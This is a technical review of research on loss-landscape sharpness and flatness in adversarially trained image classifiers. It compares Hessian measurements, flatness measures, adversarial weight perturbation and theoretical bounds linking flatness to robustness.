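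Feng and Paudice tested whether adversarial training follows the same pattern. They trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, using full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size and squared error instead of cross-entropy. The four architectures were a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, with 293,000 to 854,000 weights. The attack was FGSM with pixel budgets of 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, which are below the usual 8/255 because the aim was to compare sharpness rather than reach high robustness.

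In standard training, sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and hovered there in every case except the fully connected network at a step size of $\eta = 0.005$. In adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then began to oscillate and drifted down to well below $2/\eta$. The robust loss fell almost steadily while sharpness rose, and began to oscillate when sharpness did, but kept falling over longer periods. The same pattern appeared with Euclidean budgets, with PGD in place of FGSM, with 600 or 800 images, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

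Adversarial training changes the images at every step, so the loss surface keeps changing too. To check whether this alone causes the decline in sharpness, Feng and Paudice followed a convolutional network through standard training and measured its sharpness on images with small random perturbations. The sharpness behaved much as it does in standard training, so changing the images is not enough to cause the decline. But small random changes usually affect the loss far less than an attack does, so this control can't be used to tell which property of the attack matters.

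### A model with two weights

Feng and Paudice also prove that such a decline occurs in a simple model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that outputs $b(a+z)$ for an input $z$. The only training example has input 0 and target 0, and the attacker may move the input by up to $c$. The loss is the Huber loss, which is $s^2/2$ for an output $s$ between −1 and 1 and grows linearly beyond that. The attacker maximizes the loss by moving the input by $c$ in the direction of $a$'s sign, so the robust loss is the Huber loss of $(|a|+c)\,b$.

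Their Proposition 5.1 gives the sharpness at the end of training for small step sizes, starting from weights with $b^2-a^2$ somewhat above $2/\eta$:

$$\lambda_\infty = \frac{2}{\eta} - O(1)\ \text{ if } c = 0, \qquad\quad \lambda_\infty = O(\eta + c^2)\ \text{ if } c > 0$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, for example, $2/\eta$ is 200, while $\eta + c^2$ is 0.02. The proof assumes that training never reaches a point where the derivatives don't exist.

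The difference comes from how the weights move in the quadratic part of the loss:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(a)\,(|a|+c)\,b^2, \qquad\quad b \leftarrow \big(1-\eta\,(|a|+c)^2\big)\,b$$

Without an attacker, every point with $a = 0$ has zero loss and curvature $b^2$. If $b^2$ is above $2/\eta$, then $a$ overshoots zero by more and more, and each nonzero $a$ makes $b$ a little smaller. Once $b^2$ is just below $2/\eta$, $a$ settles at zero and $b$ stops changing. With an attacker, $b$ keeps shrinking even when $a$ is zero, by a factor of $1-\eta c^2$ per step. Eventually $b$ reaches zero, where the curvature is only $(|a|+c)^2$, and by then $a$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\eta}$.

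But a model with $b = 0$ gives the same output for every input. That is correct here because the only target is 0, but a classifier that ignores its input is useless. So although the proposition shows how an attacker can make the sharp minima of standard training disappear, it gives little reason to expect flat minima in networks that have to tell classes apart.

### Holding the attacked images fixed

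Like Liu and colleagues, Feng and Paudice held the adversarial images fixed when they computed the weight Hessian, so it does not account for how those images would change with the weights.

The shortcut can only understate the curvature of the robust loss, wherever that loss has second derivatives. Let $w_0$ be the current weights, and let $F(w)$ be the average loss on the images that are worst for $w_0$. The robust loss equals $F$ at $w_0$ and is at least $F$ everywhere else, because the attacker can always reuse the old images. The difference $D = L_{\text{robust}} - F$ therefore has a minimum at $w_0$. At a minimum, the curvature can't be negative in any direction $u$, which gives

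$$u^{\top}\nabla^2 L_{\text{robust}}(w_0)\,u \;=\; u^{\top}\nabla^2 F(w_0)\,u + u^{\top}\nabla^2 D(w_0)\,u \;\ge\; u^{\top}\nabla^2 F(w_0)\,u$$

The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of this expression over all unit vectors, so the fixed-image value can't exceed the true one.

The robust loss can have much higher curvature in the weights than the loss at a fixed perturbation. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 w^2 + 3w\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2$, where $w$ is the weight and $\delta$ is the perturbation. With $\delta$ held fixed, the curvature in $w$ is 1. If the budget is large enough to allow the worst perturbation, $\delta = 3w$, the robust loss is $5w^2$, whose curvature is 10.

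When each pixel has its own limit, many pixels sit at the edge of their range and stay there as the weights change slightly. The missing curvature is then concentrated in kinks, where the Hessian doesn't exist. In Feng and Paudice's two-weight model with $\eta = 0.01$, $c = 0.1$, $b = 14.1$ and $a$ just above zero, the robust loss is $(|a|+0.1)\,b - \tfrac12$, and its largest Hessian eigenvalue is 1, far below $2/\eta = 200$. But the slope in $a$ changes from −14.1 to 14.1 at zero, so each step moves $a$ by 0.14 and $a$ jumps back and forth across the kink.

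Something similar may have happened in their networks. The robust loss kept oscillating even though the measured sharpness fell below $2/\eta$. In a smooth bowl with that curvature, the loss would fall steadily. Kinks or unmeasured curvature could cause the oscillation, in which case the true sharpness may have fallen less than the measured sharpness. The oscillation could also come from FGSM, which only approximates the worst perturbation, so the training steps don't follow the robust loss exactly.

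The inequality assumes a perfect attacker. If a new attack on the changed network raises the loss less than the old images do, the measured robust loss can fall below $F$.

### Why the measurements differ

| | Yao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Images used for the Hessian | Clean in at least some tests | Attacked, held fixed | Attacked, held fixed |
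| Optimiser | Mini-batches with momentum | Mini-batches, with momentum (ResNet-18) or Adam (LeNet) | Full-batch gradient descent |
| Learning rate when measured | 0.01 on MNIST, 0.005 on CIFAR-10 | 0.001 for ResNet-18 | Constant throughout |
| Pixel budget ε | 0.1 on MNIST, 0.02 on CIFAR-10 | Up to 0.4 on MNIST, up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | 2/255 to 4/255 |
| Training stage | After 5 or 10 adversarial epochs that followed standard training | End of 100 (MNIST) or 200 (CIFAR-10) adversarial epochs | Throughout adversarial training |
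| Compared with | The same network before the adversarial phase | Networks trained with smaller budgets or none | Standard training with the same step size |
| Result | Flatter | Sharper as ε grows | Rises, then drifts well below $2/\eta$ |

Differences in attack budget explain little of the disagreement between Yao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, because the ranges they used overlap. The choice of images could explain it, if Yao and colleagues used clean images throughout. One could test this by computing the Hessian on both clean and adversarial images for the same networks.

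The learning rate is a likely cause of the difference between Liu and colleagues' results and Feng and Paudice's. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2024) tracked the largest eigenvalues over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 epochs and to 0.001 after 150, as it did for Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18. The eigenvalues stayed small during the first 100 epochs of adversarial training, grew about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, and were still growing at the end.

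With momentum $\kappa$ and learning rate $\eta$, the limit on stable curvature is $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$ instead of $2/\eta$. For Xu and Zhang's momentum of 0.9, it rises from 38 to 380 and then to 3,800 as the learning rate falls. Liu and colleagues measured sharpness at the end of training, when the limit was highest. Feng and Paudice never lowered the learning rate, so their limit stayed constant. A constant limit can explain why sharpness didn't keep growing in their runs, but not why it declined.

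The standard networks used for comparison also behaved very differently from one another. In Xu and Zhang's standard training, the eigenvalues rose at a learning rate of 0.01 but dropped almost to zero at 0.001. Cross-entropy probably explains the drop. Under cross-entropy, examples that a network classifies with near certainty contribute almost no curvature, as in Liu and colleagues' logistic-regression result. A standard network reaches near certainty on every training label, whereas a robust network stays less certain on attacked images. With squared error, the curvature doesn't vanish this way as the fit improves.

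Both findings could therefore be correct, because a robust network can be sharper than a standard one under cross-entropy, where the standard network's curvature has fallen almost to zero, and flatter under squared error, where the standard network's sharpness is near $2/\eta$.

The optimiser can matter as much as the attack. Yao and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. All the networks classified every training image correctly and had similar test accuracies. However, the largest Hessian eigenvalue on the training images was 0.64 with batches of 16 and 80.18 with batches of 2,048. On test images, the values were 32.78 and 3,769. The edge of stability also takes a different form with small batches. According to *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2025 that small-batch training hovers at a limit on the curvature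 along the gradients of individual batches. The largest eigenvalue of the full-data Hessian that Liu and colleagues measured therefore need not settle near $2/\eta$.

The evidence that robust networks are sharper than standard ones is strongest at the end of an ordinary training run, with cross-entropy and a falling learning rate. Xu and Zhang found that the largest eigenvalues of robust networks were much higher at that stage than those of standard ones. They also argue that a low robust training loss requires a few large eigenvalues. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in theory for a linear model, using normalised weights so that the result doesn't merely reflect their size. However, a different loss, optimiser or learning rate can greatly change how sharp a robust solution is.

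### From sharpness to barriers

One might expect a network in a sharp minimum to have a high barrier around it, but the link is weak. Suppose a path leaves a minimum $w$ in the direction $u$, a vector of length 1. After a distance $s$, a second-order approximation gives

$$L(w+su) - L(w) \approx \tfrac12\,s^2\,u^{\top}Hu$$

where $H$ is the weight Hessian at $w$. The first-order term is missing because the slope at a minimum is zero. At $s = 5$, a curvature of 0.01 along the path gives a rise of 0.125, while a curvature of 1 gives 12.5. Guessing among ten classes costs only 2.3, so in the second case the approximation has probably failed long before $s = 5$.

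Both curvatures could belong to the same network. If $H$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ with eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1, the curvature along the path is

$$u^{\top}Hu = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(u^{\top}v_i)^2$$

Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the others are negligible. The loss then has a curvature of 0.01 along a path whose direction has a cosine of 0.01 with the sharpest direction, and a curvature of 1 if the cosine is 0.1. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given eigenvector. This may be why Liu and colleagues could move a robust network's weights along random directions without changing its robust error. But the direction towards another trained network isn't random, so the curvature along it has to be measured.

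The distance between the networks also matters. The two standard VGG-16 networks that Garipov and colleagues joined were 50 units apart. The table shows how far along a line of that length the approximation reaches before the loss rises by 0.1.

| Curvature along the path | Distance for a rise of 0.1 | Share of a 50-unit line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 9% |

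Even in the flattest case, the curvature at the endpoint describes the loss over less than a tenth of the distance to the other network. The height of the barrier depends on the loss along the rest of the path. For example, if the loss along a path of length $d$ between two minima is $\tfrac{h}{2}\big(1-\cos(2\pi s/d)\big)$, the barrier is $h$ and the curvature at both ends is $2\pi^2h/d^2$. A barrier of 2 over 50 units and a barrier of 0.02 over 5 units both give an end curvature of about 0.016, so curvature measurements at the endpoints couldn't distinguish them.

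The slope of the robust loss can also matter. If a robust network sits at a kink, the loss at first rises in proportion to $s$. With a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, moving $s = 0.1$ adds 0.01 through the slope, which the Hessian does not capture, and only 0.005 through the curvature.

A fitted curve can also avoid the sharpest directions. A quadratic Bezier curve leaves $w_A$ in the direction of its movable point $c$, and fitting can shift $c$ until that direction is fairly flat. A straight line's direction is fixed by its endpoints, so a large eigenvalue is more likely to raise the loss along a line than along a curve. Liu and colleagues found both larger eigenvalues and less flat curves at larger budgets, but harder training could produce both without one causing the other.

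Yao and colleagues plotted the loss along straight lines from their standard networks to the adversarially fine-tuned ones, which shows the curvature in the direction that matters for a barrier. In every case, the loss curved less at the robust end. They don't state whether the loss rose between the two ends, or whether they plotted the clean or the robust loss. For any other pair of networks, the curvature at the start of a path is much easier to compute than the full Hessian spectrum, because $u^{\top}Hu$, where $u$ is the path's initial direction, needs only one multiplication by the Hessian $H$.

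## Whether flatter minima are more robust

Even if robust networks are neither consistently sharper nor consistently flatter than standard ones, the flatter robust networks might resist attacks better than the sharper ones. The usual argument is that training and test images define slightly different loss surfaces, so a minimum of the training loss is slightly off the minimum of the test loss. This small offset can raise the test loss sharply when the minimum is narrow but has little effect when it is wide.

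Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested on CIFAR-10 whether flatter minima are more robust, using about 75 adversarially trained networks of their own and eight public ones from RobustBench. They found a strong correlation between flatness and robust loss, but it is much less clear that flatness causes robustness.

### Measuring flatness on the robust surface

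Stutz and colleagues change a network's weights by some $\nu$, attack the changed network afresh and record how far the robust loss has risen. Their average-case measure is the mean over random changes, and their worst-case measure uses the most harmful change they can find:

$$F_{\text{avg}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L_{\text{robust}}(w+\nu)\big] - L_{\text{robust}}(w), \qquad F_{\text{worst}}(w) = \max_{\nu} L_{\text{robust}}(w+\nu) - L_{\text{robust}}(w)$$

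The change $\nu_l$ to each layer's weights $w_l$ may be at most a fixed fraction $\xi$ of their length, so $\|\nu_l\| \le \xi\,\|w_l\|$. Stutz and colleagues call both measures "flatness", but "rise" is a clearer name because a high value means a sharp minimum.

For the average-case rise, they draw ten random weight changes with $\xi = 0.5$. For the worst-case rise, they run PGD on the images and weights together, with a much smaller $\xi$, given as 0.003 in one place and 0.00075 in another. They compute a new attack for each changed network, so both measures include the effect of the attack changing with the weights, which a Hessian computed on fixed images leaves out.

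The limit depends on each layer's length because the size of the weights is partly arbitrary. Batch normalisation after a convolutional layer cancels any constant factor $s$ in that layer's weights, so $L(sw) = L(w)$ for those weights. Differentiating twice gives

$$H(sw) = \frac{1}{s^2}\,H(w)$$

Doubling the weights should therefore divide the eigenvalues by four, and halving the weights should multiply them by four. Stutz and colleagues confirmed this for the Hessian of the clean loss on one robust ResNet-18.

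| Convolutional weights multiplied by | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Robust error | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7936 | 62.8% | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 1990 | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| 2 | 505 | 62.8% | 1.27 | 6.49 |

The largest eigenvalue varies by a factor of almost 16 between networks that make the same predictions. The two rises barely change, and random sampling accounts for the small differences. Eigenvalue comparisons between separately trained networks, such as Liu and colleagues' for ResNet-18, may therefore partly reflect weight size.

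### The correlation across 75 networks

Stutz and colleagues trained only ResNet-18s, nearly all with an attack budget of 8/255 and most for 150 epochs. Some networks used another loss function, extra images, stronger image alterations or deliberately wrong labels, and others had a different learning rate, batch size or activation function. Stutz and colleagues measured each network at the end of training.

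The Pearson correlation between average-case rise and robust test loss was 0.85, so flatter networks tended to have lower robust loss. The correlation was only 0.54 for worst-case rise, which is also a less stable measure. Retraining the plain network from scratch changed its worst-case rise from 6.49 to 5.1.

Flatness of the clean loss correlated only weakly with robustness (0.27), and Stutz and colleagues had not expected it to predict robustness. The clean loss can never exceed the robust loss, but this limits only how high the clean loss can be and does little to constrain how fast either loss rises. For the plain network, the same kind of random change raised the clean loss by 0.21 and the robust loss by 1.22.

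The table shows some of the networks and their robust errors under AutoAttack. Label smoothing trains the network to assign 70% probability to the correct label instead of 100%, and label noise replaces 30% of the training labels with random ones. Early stopping keeps the most robust network from the run instead of the last one.

| Adversarial training with | Robust loss | Robust error | Robust error with early stopping | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
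|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra images | 1.18 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (strong image alterations) | 1.30 | 54.0% | 53.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 1.31 | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| EntropySGD | 1.59 | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Label noise | 1.62 | 56.2% | 55.5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Label smoothing | 2.12 | 61.2% | 54.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU activation | 3.81 | 60.0% | 53.7% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
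| No addition | 3.91 | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Above a robust loss of about 2.3, the value for guessing among ten classes, a lower loss mostly means that the network is less confident in its wrong answers, which corrects few of them. Label smoothing cut the robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12 but the robust error by only 1.6 percentage points. Below 2.3, a lower loss usually means fewer errors.

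Confidence may also explain part of the correlation. On an image that a network gets confidently wrong, cross-entropy is almost equal to the gap between the highest score and the correct class's score. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten would make both the loss on that image and its rise under a change of weights about ten times as large, without changing any predicted label. Label smoothing lowers confidence, and it roughly halved both the robust loss and the average-case rise.

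### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a rise in robust test loss that often occurs late in long adversarial training. In the plain network of Stutz and colleagues, it began shortly after the first learning rate drop at epoch 60, and the robust test loss eventually reached about 4, well above the loss from random guessing. The increases in robust loss under random and worst-case weight perturbations grew along with it, as did the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

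Wu and colleagues (2020) had already seen this pattern in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, where they plotted the loss along random directions. Their network was most robust at epoch 103 of 200, shortly after its learning rate dropped. The loss surface around the network was flat until then and became steadily sharper afterwards. By the end of training, the network classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images.

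The timing doesn't show that sharpness causes overfitting. A lower learning rate lets training settle into sharper minima and also lets the network fit the training images more closely, and either effect could occur without the other.

Flatness at the end of training seems to reflect mainly how much a network has overfitted, rather than how robust its training method could make it. Stutz and colleagues sorted 19 of their training methods into three groups by final robust error. The groups' average errors were 54.3%, 58.7% and 61.0%, and their average-case rises were 0.40, 0.69 and 1.21. With early stopping, the same groups' errors were 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%, so the sharpest group was more robust than the middle group and almost as robust as the flattest.

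Stutz and colleagues count the eight RobustBench networks, all saved by early stopping, as confirmation that flatter minima are more robust, because as a group they are flatter and more robust than most of the other networks. Within the group, however, flatter networks tend to be less robust. The values in the paper's table give a correlation of about −0.84 between average-case rise and robust loss, or −0.78 without the most extreme network.

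That extreme network has the smallest rise, 0.08, and the highest robust loss, 1.98. Its clean loss is 1.84, although it misclassifies only 15% of clean images, so it must assign low probabilities even to its correct answers. Its loss is flat because its scores for different classes hardly differ. The eight networks show that a flatter robust network isn't necessarily more robust, but they are too few and too varied in architecture to establish a general rule.

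### Training for flatness directly

Wu and colleagues tried to make networks flatter on purpose. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains a network to keep its robust loss low even after a harmful change to its weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(w+v;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation finds a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image. The outer one finds a single weight change $v$ that raises the loss across all the images together, so the two aren't interchangeable.

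For each batch, AWP first attacks the images with PGD. It then takes one step $v$ in the weights to increase the loss, computes the gradient at $w+v$, and applies that gradient to the original weights $w$. Wu and colleagues found that one such step per batch was enough.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared AWP with plain adversarial training on three datasets, using a variant of ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy under attack for the most robust network and the last network in each run.

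| Dataset | Plain, best | Plain, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.32% | 45.08% | 55.54% | 54.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.79% | 20.95% | 30.89% | 30.48% |
| SVHN | 53.22% | 45.13% | 59.49% | 55.16% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP improved robust accuracy by 9.6 points at the last checkpoint but by only 3.2 at the best one, so most of the benefit at the last checkpoint came from preventing the decline in robustness late in training. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, AWP improved robust accuracy by 3.1 points under 20-step PGD but by only 1.3 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss. Clean accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.7%.

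Yu and colleagues also varied how large a weight change they permitted. Allowing small changes raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but allowing large ones lowered it considerably. If flatness itself produced robustness, pushing harder for flatness should have kept helping for longer. However, a network of fixed size may be unable to stay accurate under large changes to both its weights and its input images at once.

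In a further test, only some of the training images influenced the weight change. Using only the images with a low robust loss stopped robust overfitting. Using only those with a high loss didn't stop it and made the network less robust. AWP may therefore work mainly by keeping the network from memorising attacked images it already classifies well.

Stutz and colleagues' AWP networks support this reading. At their usual setting, robust error on the training images was 43.1%, compared with 10.7% for the plain network, so AWP had clearly limited how closely the network fit them. AutoAugment also limited the fit, without perturbing the weights, and its final robust error was almost the same as AWP's.

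Stutz and colleagues also checked whether AWP flattens the directions it trains against. The AWP network looked particularly sharp in plots along adversarial weight directions, even though its measured worst-case rise in loss was 2.68, compared with 6.48 for the plain network. The plots cover changes of up to 2.5% of each layer's length, much larger than those in the worst-case measure, so AWP may flatten the loss only close to the trained weights.

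With a weaker AWP setting that limited weight changes to 0.1%, the average-case rise was 1.44 and the worst-case rise was 13.82. Both were higher than for the plain network, yet the robust error was 4.1 points lower. This result comes from a single training run, and worst-case rises vary between runs, but it suggests that AWP can improve robustness without producing a flatter minimum.

AWP is an intervention, so the comparisons show that it causes an improvement in robust accuracy. They don't show that the improvement comes from flatness, because AWP also changes how closely the network fits its training images.

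### From a change in the image to a change in the weights

The two kinds of change are also linked in theory. A linear layer multiplies its input by its weights, so altering the input can have the same effect as altering the weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) applied this to the last layer of a classifier in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They treat the network as a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a weight matrix $w$, which turns these features into class scores.

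Suppose an attack moves the image from $x$ to $\xi$, a Euclidean distance of at most $\delta$. If the features change by at most $L$ times the distance the image moves, and if their length is at least $r$, then the new features are

$$\phi(\xi) = \phi(x) + \Delta A\,\phi(x), \qquad \Delta \le \frac{L\delta}{r}$$

where $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Multiplying by the weights gives $w\,\phi(\xi) = (w + \Delta wA)\,\phi(x)$. The attacked image therefore gets the same scores as the clean image would get from slightly different weights, and if the loss is flat in the weights, it should change little.

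Walter and colleagues measure sharpness for one image by the squared length of the last layer's weights times the trace of their Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. For cross-entropy, this has a simple form:

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat y_j\,(1-\hat y_j)$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the probability the network assigns to class $j$. The sum approaches zero as the probability of any one class approaches one, whether or not that class is correct.

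Their main bound applies to a network at a minimum, with images scaled to a length of at most 1. For $k$ classes and $m$ features,

$$\ell(\xi) - \ell(x) \le \frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3\,k\,m\,L^6}{24\,r^3}$$

Flatness reduces only the first term. With invented but moderate values of $L = 10$, $r = 1$, $k = 10$ and $m = 512$, even $\kappa = 0$ lets the bound limit the loss increase to 0.1 only for attacks smaller than about 0.0008, less than a thousandth of the greatest permitted image length. Walter and colleagues intend the bound as an explanation, not a practical guarantee.

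### Flat and confidently wrong

To test the explanation, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. The networks had standard training, and the attack was so weak that the unscaled ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Larger factors made the loss flatter, and it increased much less under attack. At a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for part of the attack and then rose abruptly.

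For example, suppose a two-class model scores the correct class 2 higher than the other class, and an attack reduces this lead first to 1 and then to −1.

| Scores multiplied by | Loss at a lead of 2 | Loss at a lead of 1 | Loss at a lead of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 | 10.0 |

Multiplying the scores by ten makes $\kappa$ on the clean image about 500,000 times smaller. The loss hardly changes as the lead shrinks to 1, but it is far higher once the lead is negative. The attack changes the predicted label at the same point whether or not the scores are multiplied.

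Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive factor changes sharpness without changing the learned features, so this experiment is a more direct test of whether flatness causes robustness than any comparison of separately trained networks. The added flatness reduces how much small attacks increase the loss. But the rescaling can't improve robust accuracy, because it never changes which score is highest.

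Walter and colleagues then tracked sharpness during a stronger attack, ten steps of PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. Sharpness peaked in the first few steps and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept increasing. The peak marks the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Beyond it, the attacked image enters a flat region they call the "Uncanny Valley", where the network misclassifies it with high confidence. We therefore can't tell from the flatness at an image whether the network classifies it correctly.

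Confidence has opposite effects on measured sharpness in the two studies because they use different images. Walter and colleagues use mostly images that the network classifies correctly, where more confidence makes the loss flatter. Stutz and colleagues use attacked images, most of which the standard network misclassifies, and there more confidence makes the loss rise faster.

### Two faults in the bound

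Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that the bound can fail. The bound's derivation drops the slope of the loss because the network is at a minimum. But training minimises the average loss, whose slope can be zero while the slopes for individual images are nonzero.

Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, $x = 1$. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, where the slopes of the three losses cancel. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, but the bound on this increase is 0.000011, more than 210 times too small.

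Omitting the slope term also matters in trained networks. Opazo tested five CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 images each, moving the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a move of 0.1% of the features' length, the slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term, and the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every image.

The second fault is that $\kappa$ can be made arbitrarily large without changing the classifier. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes $\|w\|^2$. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles $\kappa$ on average, compared with weights centred on zero.

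Stutz and colleagues' layer-wise limits on weight changes share this weakness in principle, because they allow larger changes when the last layer has a larger norm. This probably matters little for most of their networks. Cross-entropy never pushes all classes' weights in the same direction, so weight decay gradually removes any component those weights share.

Opazo's corrected bound keeps the slope. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, $d$ is the change in the features and $D$ is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, then

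$$\ell(\phi+d) - \ell(\phi) \le \|d\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

This bound holds for any features and does not require the network to be at a minimum of the loss. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten may make $g$ tiny on a confidently correct image, but it also makes $D^2$ a hundred times larger, so confidence alone no longer makes the bound small. Neither fault undermines the rescaling experiment, which measured the loss directly.

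Yoo and Yoon (2025) present a more general theorem in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. They argue that every small change to an image has a matching change to the weights of the whole network that gives the same output, and conclude that a low loss throughout a neighbourhood of the weights implies a low loss around each image. But the matching weight change can differ from image to image, whereas the usual measures of flatness apply one change to all images and average the losses. That average can be low even when the loss rises sharply on a few images. The theorem may also require a very large neighbourhood.

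Robustness may also cause flatness. An image's robust margin is the smallest lead that the correct class keeps under any permitted attack. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on a common approximation to the largest eigenvalue of the clean loss's Hessian, which shrinks as robust margins grow. A method that enlarges these margins could therefore make a network more robust and its minimum flatter, without the flatness contributing to the robustness.

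### Sharper networks that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, 2025) question whether flatness is a sign of quality even in standard training. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the weights during training much as AWP does. They matched random seeds in each comparison and used three sharpness measures, two of which are insensitive to layer-wise rescaling.

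The regularised networks often had sharper minima, yet they generalised better and were more robust to corrupted images. Even SAM, a method designed to find flat minima, often produced sharper ones. In a test with artificial data, moving the two classes closer together made the minimum sharper even when the network classified every test example correctly. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness depends largely on the function being learned.

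The formula for $\kappa$ suggests a simpler explanation for part of this, which is that the sharper networks may just be less confident. Regularisation usually keeps a network from becoming almost fully confident on its training images, and cross-entropy loss has more curvature when the network is less confident.

Mason-Williams and colleagues assigned the training methods and matched the seeds, so they can show that regularisation changes both sharpness and performance. They didn't vary sharpness alone, so they can't isolate its effect. Their results do show that a better network need not be flatter. These results concern the clean loss and include no adversarial attacks, so they don't contradict the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found on the robust loss surface.

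They also found that the relation between flatness and generalisation depended on the training method. Flatter minima went with smaller gaps between training and test performance among unregularised networks, but not among networks trained with image alterations and SAM. The RobustBench networks likewise show that a correlation across a whole collection need not hold within part of it.

### How far a flat neighbourhood reaches

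Flatness around one network can limit the barrier to another if the second network is close enough. Suppose changing network $A$'s weights raises its robust loss by at most $h$, provided the change in each layer stays within a set limit. If network $B$ is within these limits, so is every point on the straight line from $A$ to $B$, and the robust loss along the line is at most $L_{\text{robust}}(w_A) + h$. If $B$'s robust loss is also at least as high as $A$'s, the barrier above the linear interpolation between their losses is at most $h$.

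This can apply to a network and a lightly fine-tuned copy. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees with Walter and colleagues that flatness protects only locally, but similarly argues that local flatness is enough when fine-tuning language models, because fine-tuning usually stays within the local region.

Independently trained networks are much further apart. If corresponding layers have equal length and point in unrelated directions, the distance between them is about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ times that length. Stutz and colleagues' 0.3% limit for the worst-case rise therefore covers about 0.2% of the line between the networks. Their 50% limit for the average-case rise covers about 35% from each end, but only for random directions, and the direction towards another trained network isn't random. Neither measurement includes the middle of the line, where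 barriers usually peak.

Matching neurons can bring the networks closer. If matching raised the cosine similarity between corresponding layers to 0.5, the distance between those layers would equal the norm of one layer's weights, and the two 50% neighbourhoods would meet at the midpoint. A low average-case rise in loss around both networks would then make a low barrier more plausible, but still wouldn't guarantee one.

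Flatness in robust loss can't provide a useful limit for a standard and a robust network. If the robust loss is 1.5 at the robust network and 5.0 at the standard one, the worst-case rise is at least 3.5 in any neighbourhood of the robust network that includes the standard one. Measuring from the standard network doesn't help either, because both measures subtract the starting loss. A standard network could have a small rise because its robust loss is almost equally bad in every direction.
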